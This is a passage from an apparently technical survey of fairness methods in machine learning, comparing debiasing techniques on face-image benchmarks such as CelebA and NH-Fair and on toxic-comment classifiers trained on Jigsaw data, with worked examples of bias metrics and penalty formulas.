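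Splitting the data between heads leaves each head with fewer examples. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) repeated the test with a much smaller version of CIFAR-10S. The bias score of domain-independent training was nearly seven times as high as with the full data, and its accuracy on colour images was only 59 per cent.

**Generated images** are Ramaswamy and colleagues' own remedy. They start from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers *z* into a realistic face. Using ordinary classifiers to label 10,000 generated faces, they find which changes to the numbers alter the target attribute and which alter perceived gender. For every *z* they then compute a partner *z′* that keeps the first and reverses the second:

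$$h_t(z') = h_t(z), \qquad h_g(z') = -h_g(z)$$

The function *h_t* scores the target attribute and *h_g* scores gender. The method pairs a generated image of a woman with a hat with one of a man with a hat, and adds both to the training data with the same label. With 160,000 such pairs added to the real photographs, the average equal opportunity gap fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points on gender-independent attributes, from 25.7 to 23.4 on gender-dependent ones and from 21.5 to 16.5 on inconsistently labelled ones. Average precision, a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell by about one point. The gains are modest, and the confidence intervals are wide, at three to five points either way for each gap.

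Extra images helped only when they made the data more balanced. In a further experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues added generated faces without their paired counterparts, and the gaps were larger than with real photographs alone.

They also compared their method with domain-independent training. For attributes with a mild gender imbalance (less than 70 per cent of the positive examples come from one gender), the gap was 6.0 points with generated pairs and 7.0 with domain-independent training, a difference too small to show which is better. For attributes with a stronger imbalance, domain-independent training did clearly better on average, with a gap of 14.9 points against 23.9 for generated pairs. Simple reweighting had the smallest average gap of any method they tried, 5.7 points, but it also had the lowest average precision, and they judged that it had pushed the bias in the opposite direction.

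**Contrastive representations** are learned by training a network to give similar features to images with the same label and different features to images with different labels. If most smiling people in the data are women, the network can do much of this by separating women from men. Fair supervised contrastive loss (FSCL), a 2022 method, counters this by training the network to give similar features to images that share a label but come from different groups, such as a smiling man and a smiling woman. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the finished features.

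**Random augmentation** is much simpler and was not designed for fairness. RandAugment, the version that fairness researchers have tested, applies a few randomly chosen changes to each training photograph, such as a rotation or a sideways shift, so the network sees many variants of the same face. It does this regardless of group and leaves the groups' proportions unchanged. Ramaswamy and colleagues' result with unpaired faces gives little reason to expect it to narrow a gap between groups.

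### NH-Fair: thirteen methods on seven datasets

Tan and colleagues tested most of these ideas in NH-Fair, a benchmark that also covers large vision-language models. The main comparison uses ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs. They trained it with the standard method and with thirteen others.

Five of the methods change the data: random augmentation, resampling, mixup (which blends two photographs from different groups, along with their labels), bias mimicking (which samples the data so that every label has the same mix of groups) and fair influential sampling (which adds examples that seem likely to help both accuracy and fairness). Most of the others change the training. They include gap regularization, FSCL, LAFTR (an adversarial method), GroupDRO (which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss) and MCDP (which penalizes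 the largest local difference between the groups' score distributions). Decoupled classifiers are closely related to domain-independent training, but they require each person's group label at test time. The last two methods start from a trained model: DFR retrains its final layer on balanced data, and OxonFair is a post-processing toolkit.

Earlier comparisons often used the same training settings for every method. Tan and colleagues instead searched for good settings separately for each method on each dataset, trying 100 to 200 combinations of optimizer (the rule for updating the network), learning rate, weight decay and the method's own parameters. They then averaged the results of five runs. The benchmark took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

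The task on CelebA was to predict wavy hair. Each fairness score is 100 minus the gap, which for equalized odds is the average of the gaps for the two labels. The table gives the gaps themselves, in points, for ten of the fourteen models.

| Method, CelebA | Accuracy | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.6 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 18.1 | 32.8 |
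| Random augmentation | 86.7 | 83.9 | 90.7 | 18.3 | 32.6 |
| Mixup | 85.6 | 82.7 | 89.6 | 12.9 | 29.2 |
| Resampling | 86.4 | 83.4 | 90.4 | 18.2 | 32.6 |
| Bias mimicking | 85.9 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 86.4 | 83.5 | 90.4 | 19.4 | 33.3 |
| FSCL | 85.6 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 14.6 | 30.3 |
| Gap regularization | 85.6 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 77.1 | 84.7 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
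| GroupDRO | 86.1 | 83.5 | 89.8 | 21.3 | 33.6 |

Gap regularization raised the equalized odds score from 81.9 to 93.9, cutting the gap by about two-thirds, while accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.6 per cent. By most standards that is a small loss of accuracy for the gain in fairness, but accuracy fell for both groups, so the method fails the no-harm condition. The score also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points over the five runs, compared with 0.6 for plain training. Anyone who trains a single model this way may therefore get a much larger or smaller gap than the average suggests.

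MCDP reduced the demographic parity gap from 32.8 to 6.9 points but lowered accuracy by more than six points. Only mixup and FSCL also narrowed the equalized odds gap, and each lowered accuracy by about a point. The other nine methods left that gap about the same or widened it.

Two careful annotators disagree roughly 30 per cent of the time on the attribute used in these results. Differences of a few tenths of a point in accuracy, such as the one between plain training and random augmentation, are much smaller than the likely error in the labels. The large change from gap regularization is harder to dismiss, though it may partly reflect how annotators judged men's and women's hair.

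The other six datasets are a useful check. UTKFace, FairFace and Facet also show people, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k show skin conditions, and Waterbirds shows birds against backgrounds of water or land. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the equalized odds gap. For the two skin datasets, the first figure is instead AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

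| Dataset: label, groups | Plain training | Random augmentation | Gap regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, gender | 86.6 / 18.1 | 86.7 / 18.3 | 85.6 / 6.1 |
| UTKFace: gender, race | 92.8 / 2.4 | 93.2 / 2.4 | 92.5 / 1.9 |
| FairFace: race, gender | 66.8 / 3.8 | 68.4 / 3.9 | 65.0 / 3.9 |
| Facet: visible face, gender | 67.6 / 3.5 | 67.8 / 3.3 | 67.0 / 1.1 |
| HAM10000: malignant, age | 88.4 / 11.8 | 89.1 / 11.6 | 85.0 / 1.9 |
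| Fitzpatrick17k: malignant, skin type | 89.7 / 5.1 | 91.3 / 4.4 | 89.6 / 4.5 |
| Waterbirds: species, background | 85.6 / 33.5 | 86.1 / 31.0 | 86.5 / 12.5 |

Gap regularization showed a fairly consistent trade-off across the seven image datasets. It narrowed the equalized odds gap on six of them and lowered accuracy or AUC on six.

Tan and colleagues recommend trying random augmentation first, and say it consistently improves parity without loss of accuracy. Their figures support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about parity. Accuracy or AUC rose on all seven datasets, and the worse-served group did better on six and as well as before on the seventh. But the accuracy gap between groups shrank on only two datasets, Facet and Fitzpatrick17k, and grew slightly on the other five. The equalized odds gap narrowed slightly on four. Random augmentation mostly made the model better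 for everyone, which is useful and the opposite of levelling down, but someone who needs a smaller gap will usually need another method. Most of the improvements were no larger than the variation between runs, with FairFace the clearest exception.

Tan and colleagues ranked the methods across seven datasets and found that most fairness methods did not significantly outperform well-tuned plain training. A test on so few datasets can detect only large and consistent differences, so it doesn't prove that the methods are useless. Several datasets also left little to improve, since plain training already had an equalized odds gap below 4 points on UTKFace, FairFace and Facet.

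How well the baseline performs depends a good deal on tuning. On CelebA, plain training left a difference of 7.9 points between the groups' accuracies with the optimizer Adam and 6.8 points with SGD, another common optimizer. Switching from Adam to SGD reduced the difference more than any of the thirteen methods did. A fairness method could therefore look better than plain training just because it was tuned more carefully.

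No method performed best on every dataset. MCDP, for example, had the highest AUC on Fitzpatrick17k and the lowest on HAM10000, although the task on both is to tell malignant skin conditions from benign ones. One likely reason is that plain training produced a much larger demographic parity gap on HAM10000. The gap there was about 18 points between younger and older patients, and MCDP removed almost all of it. On Fitzpatrick17k the gap was under 6 points, so MCDP's penalty had much less to change.

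Random augmentation and the fairness methods do different things, so combining them seems natural. Tan and colleagues tried this on two datasets. On UTKFace, adding random augmentation to GroupDRO raised accuracy from 92.5 to 92.9 per cent and cut the accuracy gap from 2.4 to 1.6 points. On HAM10000, adding it to MCDP recovered more than four points of AUC but brought back much of the equalized odds gap, which rose from 0.5 to 7.2 points.

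### Other comparisons on images

In *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Deep Learning Models*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also tested thirteen methods with ResNet-18, though only a few were the same as Tan and colleagues'. They used the default settings from each method's original paper and ran every experiment ten times. The models had to predict blond hair on CelebA, gender on UTKFace and objects on CIFAR-10S. On UTKFace, they measured fairness separately by race and by age.

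On the same dataset and task, domain-independent training had the smallest equalized odds gap of all thirteen methods when groups were defined by race (1.6 points), but the third largest when they were defined by age (81 points). It also did best on CIFAR-10S, the dataset on which its inventors had tested it, but came fifth on CelebA. Yang and colleagues conclude that results from one dataset are hard to generalize to others, and suspect that many methods fit the particular datasets used to develop them.

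On CelebA, undersampling left the smallest gap, at 4.8 points. This method discards examples until all combinations of group and label are equally common. Oversampling, which duplicates the rare examples instead, left a gap of 43.8 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, because a large network can memorize photographs that are repeated in training. In NH-Fair, resampling did not reduce the gap on CelebA, but the label there was wavy hair rather than blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1 per cent of CelebA's training photographs, so rebalancing changes the blond-hair task drastically. It may have much less to correct for wavy hair.

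Yang and colleagues preferred bias mimicking overall, which had the highest accuracy on almost every dataset and reasonable fairness gaps. Their fairness results leave out plain training, so they show which methods were fairer than others, but not whether any was fairer than plain training. In NH-Fair, bias mimicking had the highest AUC on HAM10000, but on CelebA it was less accurate than plain training and had a wider equalized odds gap.

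*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023) compared eleven methods on medical images and found that none significantly improved fairness over plain training, which agrees with NH-Fair. Both benchmarks emphasize their finding that the way researchers choose the final model affects the results, and both gave plain training a fair chance.

The image studies agree most clearly that adversarial training performs poorly. It had the widest gaps of any in-processing method on most of Yang and colleagues' tasks. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison, it left an average equal opportunity gap of 23.9 points, against 16.7 for generated pairs. In NH-Fair, the adversarial method LAFTR took over 50 per cent longer than plain training on CelebA and had almost the same accuracy and a slightly wider equalized odds gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that hiding the group is the wrong aim, because other features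 can still reveal it and removing those features also removes useful information.

They also found that post-processing did worse than the other two kinds of intervention. All three of the post-processing methods they tested add patterns to the input photograph that are meant to stop a finished model from picking up the person's group, so they have the same weakness as adversarial training. None of them adjusts thresholds, so their poor results don't necessarily contradict the evidence from tables, and we can learn little from them about whether per-group thresholds would work on faces.

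## How are fairness methods tested on toxic-comment text, and what has been found?

The 1.8 million comments in the Jigsaw dataset come from Civil Comments, a service that ran comment sections for news websites. Jigsaw, a Google unit, published them with labels, so papers call the dataset either "Jigsaw" or "Civil Comments". Some papers also use "Jigsaw" for an older collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

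For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each comment was very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. Studies usually count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. For the 450,000 comments with identity labels, raters picked the identities from a list. People can catch references to an identity that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". The team used a model to find some of these comments by selecting ones likely to mention an identity, so the subset is not a random sample.

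Toxic comments are much more common among those that mention certain identities:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

A model trained on this data can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse and then flag harmless comments that contain it.

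### Mentioned identity and author identity

In a census table or a face photograph, the sensitive attribute describes the person the classifier judges, but on Jigsaw it describes what the comment is about. A gay man's comment about his own wedding and a stranger's comment insulting him both count as comments that mention gay people, while a Muslim woman's comment about football belongs to no group. A gap between groups on Jigsaw therefore measures whether the classifier treats talk about a group differently, for example by flagging harmless discussion of Islam. It can't show whether the classifier flags comments by Muslims more often than comments by other people.

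Papers sometimes confuse the groups a comment mentions with the groups its writer belongs to. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the Civil Comments labels as the gender, race and religion of the people who wrote the comments. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Your fairness may vary* that the dataset has no information about who wrote the text. They also note that the groups overlap, which groups of people in a table usually don't. In their test data, 40 per cent of the comments that mention men also mention women.

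Online text rarely comes with its author's traits, and inferring them raises privacy concerns. Some datasets infer them anyway, including the multilingual Twitter corpus, which *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used alongside Jigsaw. This corpus groups tweets by author traits such as age and gender. A gap between these groups is closer to a gap on Adult than a gap on Jigsaw is, because it compares how the classifier treats different people. But a short tweet may contain little evidence of its author's gender, whereas a comment that mentions women usually does so explicitly.

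### Template sentences

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that avoids the messiness of real comments by filling simple sentence patterns with different identity terms. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), which reused the method, lists patterns such as "I am (identity term)" and "Being (identity term) is (adjective)". The original set has about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, and uses 50 identity terms. When two sentences differ only in the identity term, any difference in the scores a classifier gives them must come from that term.

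The usual summary is the false positive equality difference. It compares the false positive rate for each term *t* with the overall rate and adds up the differences:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of all harmless sentences but 40 per cent of those containing "gay", that term adds 30 percentage points to the sum. A matching measure does the same for false negatives. A longer list of terms tends to give a larger sum, so results from different lists aren't comparable.

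Researchers still use the template set. Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, deliberately trained a biased classifier on the older Wikipedia comments. A second program, rewarded for accuracy on both ordinary comments and template sentences, then adjusted the weights in the classifier's last layer by trial and error. Accuracy rose from 54.5 to 62.2 per cent on the templates but fell from 79.7 to 74.9 per cent on ordinary comments. Always giving the same answer would score about 50 per cent on the templates, so the edited model was still poor at telling toxic templates from harmless ones.

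### Three AUCs

Dixon and colleagues also proposed a measure called pinned AUC. A follow-up from the same team, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), found that it is unreliable when groups have different shares of toxic comments, as they do in real data. Borkan and colleagues replaced it with measures that don't have this problem.

AUC here is the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one. The three new measures differ in where the two comments come from. Write *s* for the model's score, *g* for comments that mention the group, and *b* for the background, meaning all other comments:

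$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = P\big(s(\text{toxic}_g) > s(\text{harmless}_g)\big)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P\big(s(\text{toxic}_b) > s(\text{harmless}_g)\big)$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = P\big(s(\text{toxic}_g) > s(\text{harmless}_b)\big)$$

BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") falls when harmless comments that mention the group score higher than abusive comments that don't, which leads to false positives for the group. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") falls when abusive comments that mention the group score lower than harmless comments that don't, which leads to false negatives.

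Suppose a model has scored eleven comments:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the group | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.95 |

The BPSN AUC compares each of the three toxic background comments with each of the three harmless comments about the group. The toxic comment at 0.50 scores higher than one of the harmless comments, the one at 0.65 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.95 scores higher than all three. That puts 6 of 9 pairs in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. The subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.0 because every pair they compare is in the right order. The AUC over all eleven comments is 0.90, which shows little about where the errors are.

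No single cut-off avoids errors for this model. At 0.45 it catches every toxic comment but also flags two of the three harmless comments about the group. At 0.75 it flags nothing harmless but misses two of the three toxic background comments. Using 0.75 for comments that mention the group and 0.45 for the rest would produce no errors. This is the per-group threshold from the tabular studies, except that here a program could try to detect the group from the text.

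A score shift can also be too small to rank any harmless comment above a toxic one. Borkan and colleagues added average equality gaps to detect such shifts by comparing comments about the group with background comments that have the same label. For harmless comments, the gap is one half minus the chance that a background comment scores higher than one about the group. In the example, the background comment scores higher in 1 of 9 pairs, so the gap is 0.39 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, where zero means no shift.

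This gives five numbers for every identity, which makes models hard to rank. Jigsaw's public competition on this data used a single score. According to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), the competition combined each AUC across nine identities with a power mean, a kind of average that here gave extra weight to the worst results.

Other researchers have compared false positive rates for comments with and without identity mentions. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) did this and also tested classifiers on tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention identities. It counted every flagged tweet as a false positive, on the doubtful assumption that politicians would not tweet toxic content.

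### Overlapping groups in CivilComments-WILDS

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on a different mix of data from the one they were trained on, includes the 450,000 comments as CivilComments-WILDS. This benchmark groups comments by which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic, which makes 16 groups. For example, toxic comments that mention men are one group, and non-toxic comments that mention men are another. The main measure is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

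The split by label is important because most comments are harmless. A model that never flags anything would be 85 per cent accurate on comments that mention men. With the split, its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misses every toxic comment.

Every CelebA photograph belongs to exactly one combination of gender and hair colour. In the toxic-comment data, a harmless comment about Muslim women counts in two groups, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities counts in none. A method that gives each group its own weight therefore needs a rule for assigning such comments to a group. The groups also differ greatly in size. In the version that *Change is Hard* (Yang et al.) uses, the largest has 31,282 training comments and the smallest 1,003.

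A fairness method can make a classifier more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a way to find the words that a classifier uses as shortcuts, without needing identity labels. It recovered six of the eight WILDS identities, whereas a simpler search for words associated with toxicity found only insults. For all eight identities, the model debiased with UNMASK was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than a model debiased with the simpler search. Weakening the link between identity and toxicity reduced false positives but let through more abuse aimed at the same groups, so a test that measured only false positives would show only the improvement.

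### Adding harmless comments and swapping identity words

Dixon and colleagues traced the bias to the training data, where some identity terms appear mostly in toxic comments. To correct this, they added harmless comments containing those terms until comments with those terms were toxic about as often as comments with other words. This is pre-processing, like reweighing a table, but it adds new examples.

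Jigsaw used the method in Perspective, its public service for scoring toxicity. Borkan and colleagues compared a version of Perspective from before the change with a later one. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". An AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

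The gains on real comments were narrower. Most results improved for comments shorter than 100 characters, where the team had added the most examples, but changed little over comments of all lengths. Results did not improve for groups for which the team had added nothing, such as Black and Asian people. This suggests that the added comments caused the improvement, although five releases separate the two versions and other changes may have contributed.

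Another approach compares each comment with a copy in which the identity term is changed. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. Counterfactual augmentation adds such copies to the training data with the same labels as the originals. "Gay" then appears as often as "straight" in both toxic and harmless comments, so which of the two words a comment contains no longer helps the model predict its label.

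Swapping identity words in a comment only makes sense if the label stays correct, which it often doesn't. "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" isn't, so the copy would get the wrong label. A joke that relies on a stereotype about Jewish people may be abusive but may make no sense when told about Christians. Word lists also swap words used in unrelated senses, turning "black coffee" into "white coffee". Other swaps produce false but harmless sentences, such as one about the year straight couples won the right to marry. These do less damage because the label is still right.

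Delaney and colleagues found that swapping narrowed the equal opportunity gap on the Twitter corpus but widened it on Jigsaw. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead uses swapped sentences after training. It adds a small adjustable layer to the trained toxicity classifier and tunes it so that swaps change the predictions less and identity mentions trigger fewer false alarms, while other predictions stay close to the original.

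### Six methods on the same comments

The broadest recent comparison is by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They took BERT and RoBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on labelled comments from two samples, which they call Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They grouped comments by the race, gender or religion mentioned, and left out comments with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

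Besides identity swapping, the study tested five methods. Group balance equalizes the number of training comments per group, and group-class balance also evens out the labels. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the model relies less on any one feature. Attention entropy discourages the model from concentrating on a few words, and causal debiasing aims to keep predictions stable when the identity mentioned in a comment changes.

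They measured gaps in error rates and also a quantity called individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes when the identity does. For a comment *x* about group *g*, it is

$$\text{IU}(x) = \Big|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \Big|$$

where *f* is the model's probability for the class it predicted, *G* is the set of groups and *x*^(g′) is the copy that mentions group *g′* instead. If a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70 per cent chance of being toxic, and its Christian and Jewish versions 50 and 60 per cent, the result is 15 points.

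The table shows BERT's results for race on Civil Comments. Figures are in per cent or percentage points, and gaps are between comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Change under swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Group balance | 79.3 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Group-class balance | 78.0 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
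| Identity swapping | 76.8 | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Dropout | 78.5 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Attention entropy | 79.2 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.8 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.8 |

Identity swapping worked as intended in one respect: both models' outputs changed less when identity terms were swapped, on both samples and for all three kinds of identity. But it widened the false positive gap for race in all eight comparisons, which covered both models, both samples, and training on race alone or on all identities together. On Civil Comments, it also widened the false negative gap for race every time. A likely reason is that comments about Black people and comments about white people differ in more than the identity term, so a model that ignores the term can still make more errors on one set than on the other.

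Dropout barely changed anything for race, but on Civil Comments it cut the false negative gap for gender from 12.0 points with plain BERT to 3.5. Identity swapping cut the gap to 7.6. No method improved every measure for every identity. Even when measured by how much predictions change when identity terms are swapped, the six methods beat plain training in only 36 of 72 comparisons on Civil Comments.

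Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The Jigsaw sample's test set has only 200 comments for each religion, and most are harmless, so missing a few toxic comments can change the false negative rate a lot. The disparity in that rate between religions ranged from 13 to 64 percentage points, depending on the model and method. The two samples also come from the same collection of comments, so a result that holds on both is weaker confirmation than it would be if they came from separate collections.

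Wang and colleagues then tried a penalty of their own. They used standard techniques to estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction, and added a cost to the training loss when identity words contributed a lot:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The penalty substantially reduced the false negative gap for all three kinds of identity, often with little or no loss of accuracy. It looks more dependable than the six older methods, but Wang and colleagues tuned its strength α separately for each fairness measure, which may have given it an advantage.

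They also report that gaps in error rates on a validation set were no better than chance at predicting how finished models would rank on the test set. The change under swaps was much more predictable. The validation set had 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. With a set of this size, a team choosing a model by its gaps in error rates could easily pick the wrong one.

### Differences between models and random seeds

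Baldini and colleagues measured how much the gap varies without a fairness method. They fine-tuned 14 language models, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Jigsaw and on HateXplain, a smaller set of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They compared comments that mention a topic, such as religion, with comments that don't. Like Cruz and Hardt, they used the larger component of the equalized odds gap. Since a model that never flags anything is about 92 per cent accurate on Jigsaw, they reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments.

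The models were similar in accuracy but not in fairness. The equalized odds gap differed between models by up to 10 points on Jigsaw and 15 on HateXplain. Larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak (−0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain), with model size accounting for about 13 and 4 per cent of the variation, respectively. The models also differed in design and training text, which may explain the correlation instead.

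They then trained the same models again with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layers, and has nothing to do with fairness. On Jigsaw, changing the seed moved the gap by up to 5 points. On HateXplain, the gap for the largest DeBERTa model ranged from 11 to 30 points, while the model's balanced accuracy stayed between 79 and 80 per cent. If a fairness method narrows the gap by 3 points in a single run on Jigsaw, the seed alone may explain the change.

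On Jigsaw, adding training data kept shrinking the fairness gap after accuracy had levelled off, so a team that stops collecting data when accuracy stops rising may stop too early. This pattern did not appear on HateXplain.

Baldini and colleagues also applied two existing post-processing methods developed for tables. One, Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method, greatly reduced the gap with some loss of accuracy, but it could not be adjusted to make a milder correction.

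The other, Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the scores before applying a cut-off and lets the user choose how large a gap to allow. With BERT on Jigsaw, it cut the gap from 18 to 8 points for religion and from 10 to 5 for gender, but only from 10 to 9 for race. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent for religion. The gap also shrank for most of the narrower groups. It fell from 20 to 11 points for comments that mention Muslims, but stayed at 15 for those that mention LGBT people. The reductions for religion and gender are at least as large as the differences between random seeds, which makes this some of the better evidence that a fairness method helps on text.

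### Annotators and dialect

All these error rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, and Baldini and colleagues found comments in their data whose labels they disagreed with. If raters are more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentions a certain group, a classifier that copies their labels will show no gap in error rates, much like one that copies different standards for men's and women's hair on CelebA.

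The clearest evidence of such a bias concerns groups defined by how people write rather than what they write about. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) builds on a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that non-expert annotators were more likely than experts to label text as abusive, especially text in African American English. Models trained on those labels flagged ordinary text in that dialect more often.

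Iftimie and Zinn used about 100,000 tweets that annotators had labelled as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. A separate program had estimated each tweet's dialect from its wording. Plain RoBERTa wrongly labelled 8.9 per cent of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent of those in white-aligned English. It wrongly labelled tweets as normal more often in white-aligned English (8.1 per cent) than in African American English (2.9 per cent).

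Two adversarial methods used a second classifier trained to predict the dialect. Its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to mostly below 35, but the gap in false positives hardly changed. Random guessing between two dialects would be right about half the time, so such low accuracy may mean that the network had learned to cause wrong predictions without removing the information about dialect.

The methods did better when both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training data. False "abusive" labels for African American English fell from 10.7 to 8.6 per cent with either method. But false "hateful" labels for the dialect rose from 1.5 to 4.4 per cent with one method and 3.4 with the other, so the models may partly have replaced one false label with another. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the abusive and hateful classes, the gains disappeared.

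## What happens when the same methods are run on tables, images and text?

Most studies of fairness methods use one kind of data, and studies of tables, faces and comments tend to test different methods, so when their results disagree, the cause could be either the data or the methods. Three studies ran the same method or methods on all three kinds of data, which helps to separate these two causes. Chuang and Mroueh tested their own method, Fair Mixup. Han and colleagues compared several in-processing methods in their benchmark, FFB. Delaney and colleagues tested OxonFair, a toolkit that sets per-group thresholds.

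### How the methods work

Most of the methods in these studies add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the training loss. They differ in what the penalty measures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out the common choices side by side in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*.

In gap regularization, the penalty is the difference between the groups' average scores. To target equalized odds, it takes that difference separately for each label and adds the two:

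$$L_{\text{fair}} = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid S=A, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid S=B, Y=y]\,\big|$$

The computer estimates these averages from a batch, the small set of examples it uses for one training step, so each batch needs enough people from both groups. On the Adult dataset, Chuang and Mroueh drew 500 men and 500 women for every batch when targeting demographic parity.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) compares the whole spread of scores in each group. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two very different ones. With two groups, the formula reduces to

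$$\text{HSIC} = c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]\Big)$$

where *a* and *a′* are the scores of two random members of group A, *b* and *b′* are those of two random members of B, and *c* depends on the sizes of the groups. If both groups have the same spread of scores, then two scores from different groups are on average as similar as two from the same group, and the expression is zero.

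HSIC can detect differences between groups whose average scores are the same. In Chuang and Mroueh's example, 60 per cent of one group score 1 and the rest score 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6. Gap regularization applies no penalty because both groups average 0.6. With a standard bell-shaped kernel of width 0.5, the bracket in the HSIC formula comes to about 0.585 + 1 − 1.261 = 0.32, so the HSIC penalty is still above zero.

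Mutual information is another measure of dependence, and the penalty based on it is known as the prejudice remover:

$$L_{\text{fair}} = \sum_{\hat y, s} p(\hat y, s)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y, s)}{p(\hat y)\,p(s)}$$

The mutual information between group and prediction is zero when knowing someone's group doesn't help to guess the prediction. It is about 0.025 nats for a classifier that selects 38 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of an equally large one.

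Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula with a second model, the adversary *a*, which tries to guess the group from the classifier's output:

$$\min_f \max_a \; L_{\text{task}}(f) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(a, f)$$

Here *L*ₐdᵥ is the adversary's error, and the first term is the ordinary training loss. The adversary is trained to reduce its error, while the classifier is trained to increase it. Because both models keep changing, the classifier's objective shifts throughout training. Variants such as LAFTR give the adversary the network's internal features instead of its predictions.

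Fair Mixup starts from gap regularization but looks at what happens between the groups as well. It blends a random member of group A with a random member of B, with *t* as B's share of the blend, and tracks the model's average score as *t* goes from 0 to 1:

$$\mu_f(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big((1-t)\,x_A + t\,x_B\big)\big], \qquad L_{\text{fair}} = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{d\mu_f(t)}{dt}\right| dt$$

The penalty adds up every rise and fall in the model's average score between group A and group B. Suppose the average score is 0.30 for group A, climbs to 0.60 halfway and drops to 0.35 for group B. The gap between the groups is only 0.05, but the penalty is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The penalty can never be smaller than the gap. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the average score changes in a straight line, so the penalty equals the gap and Fair Mixup is the same as gap regularization.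 The two methods differ only for nonlinear models, such as neural networks.

Fair Mixup trains the classifier on real examples and uses blended examples only for the penalty, unlike plain mixup, which trains the classifier on blended examples with blended labels.

### Fair Mixup's first test

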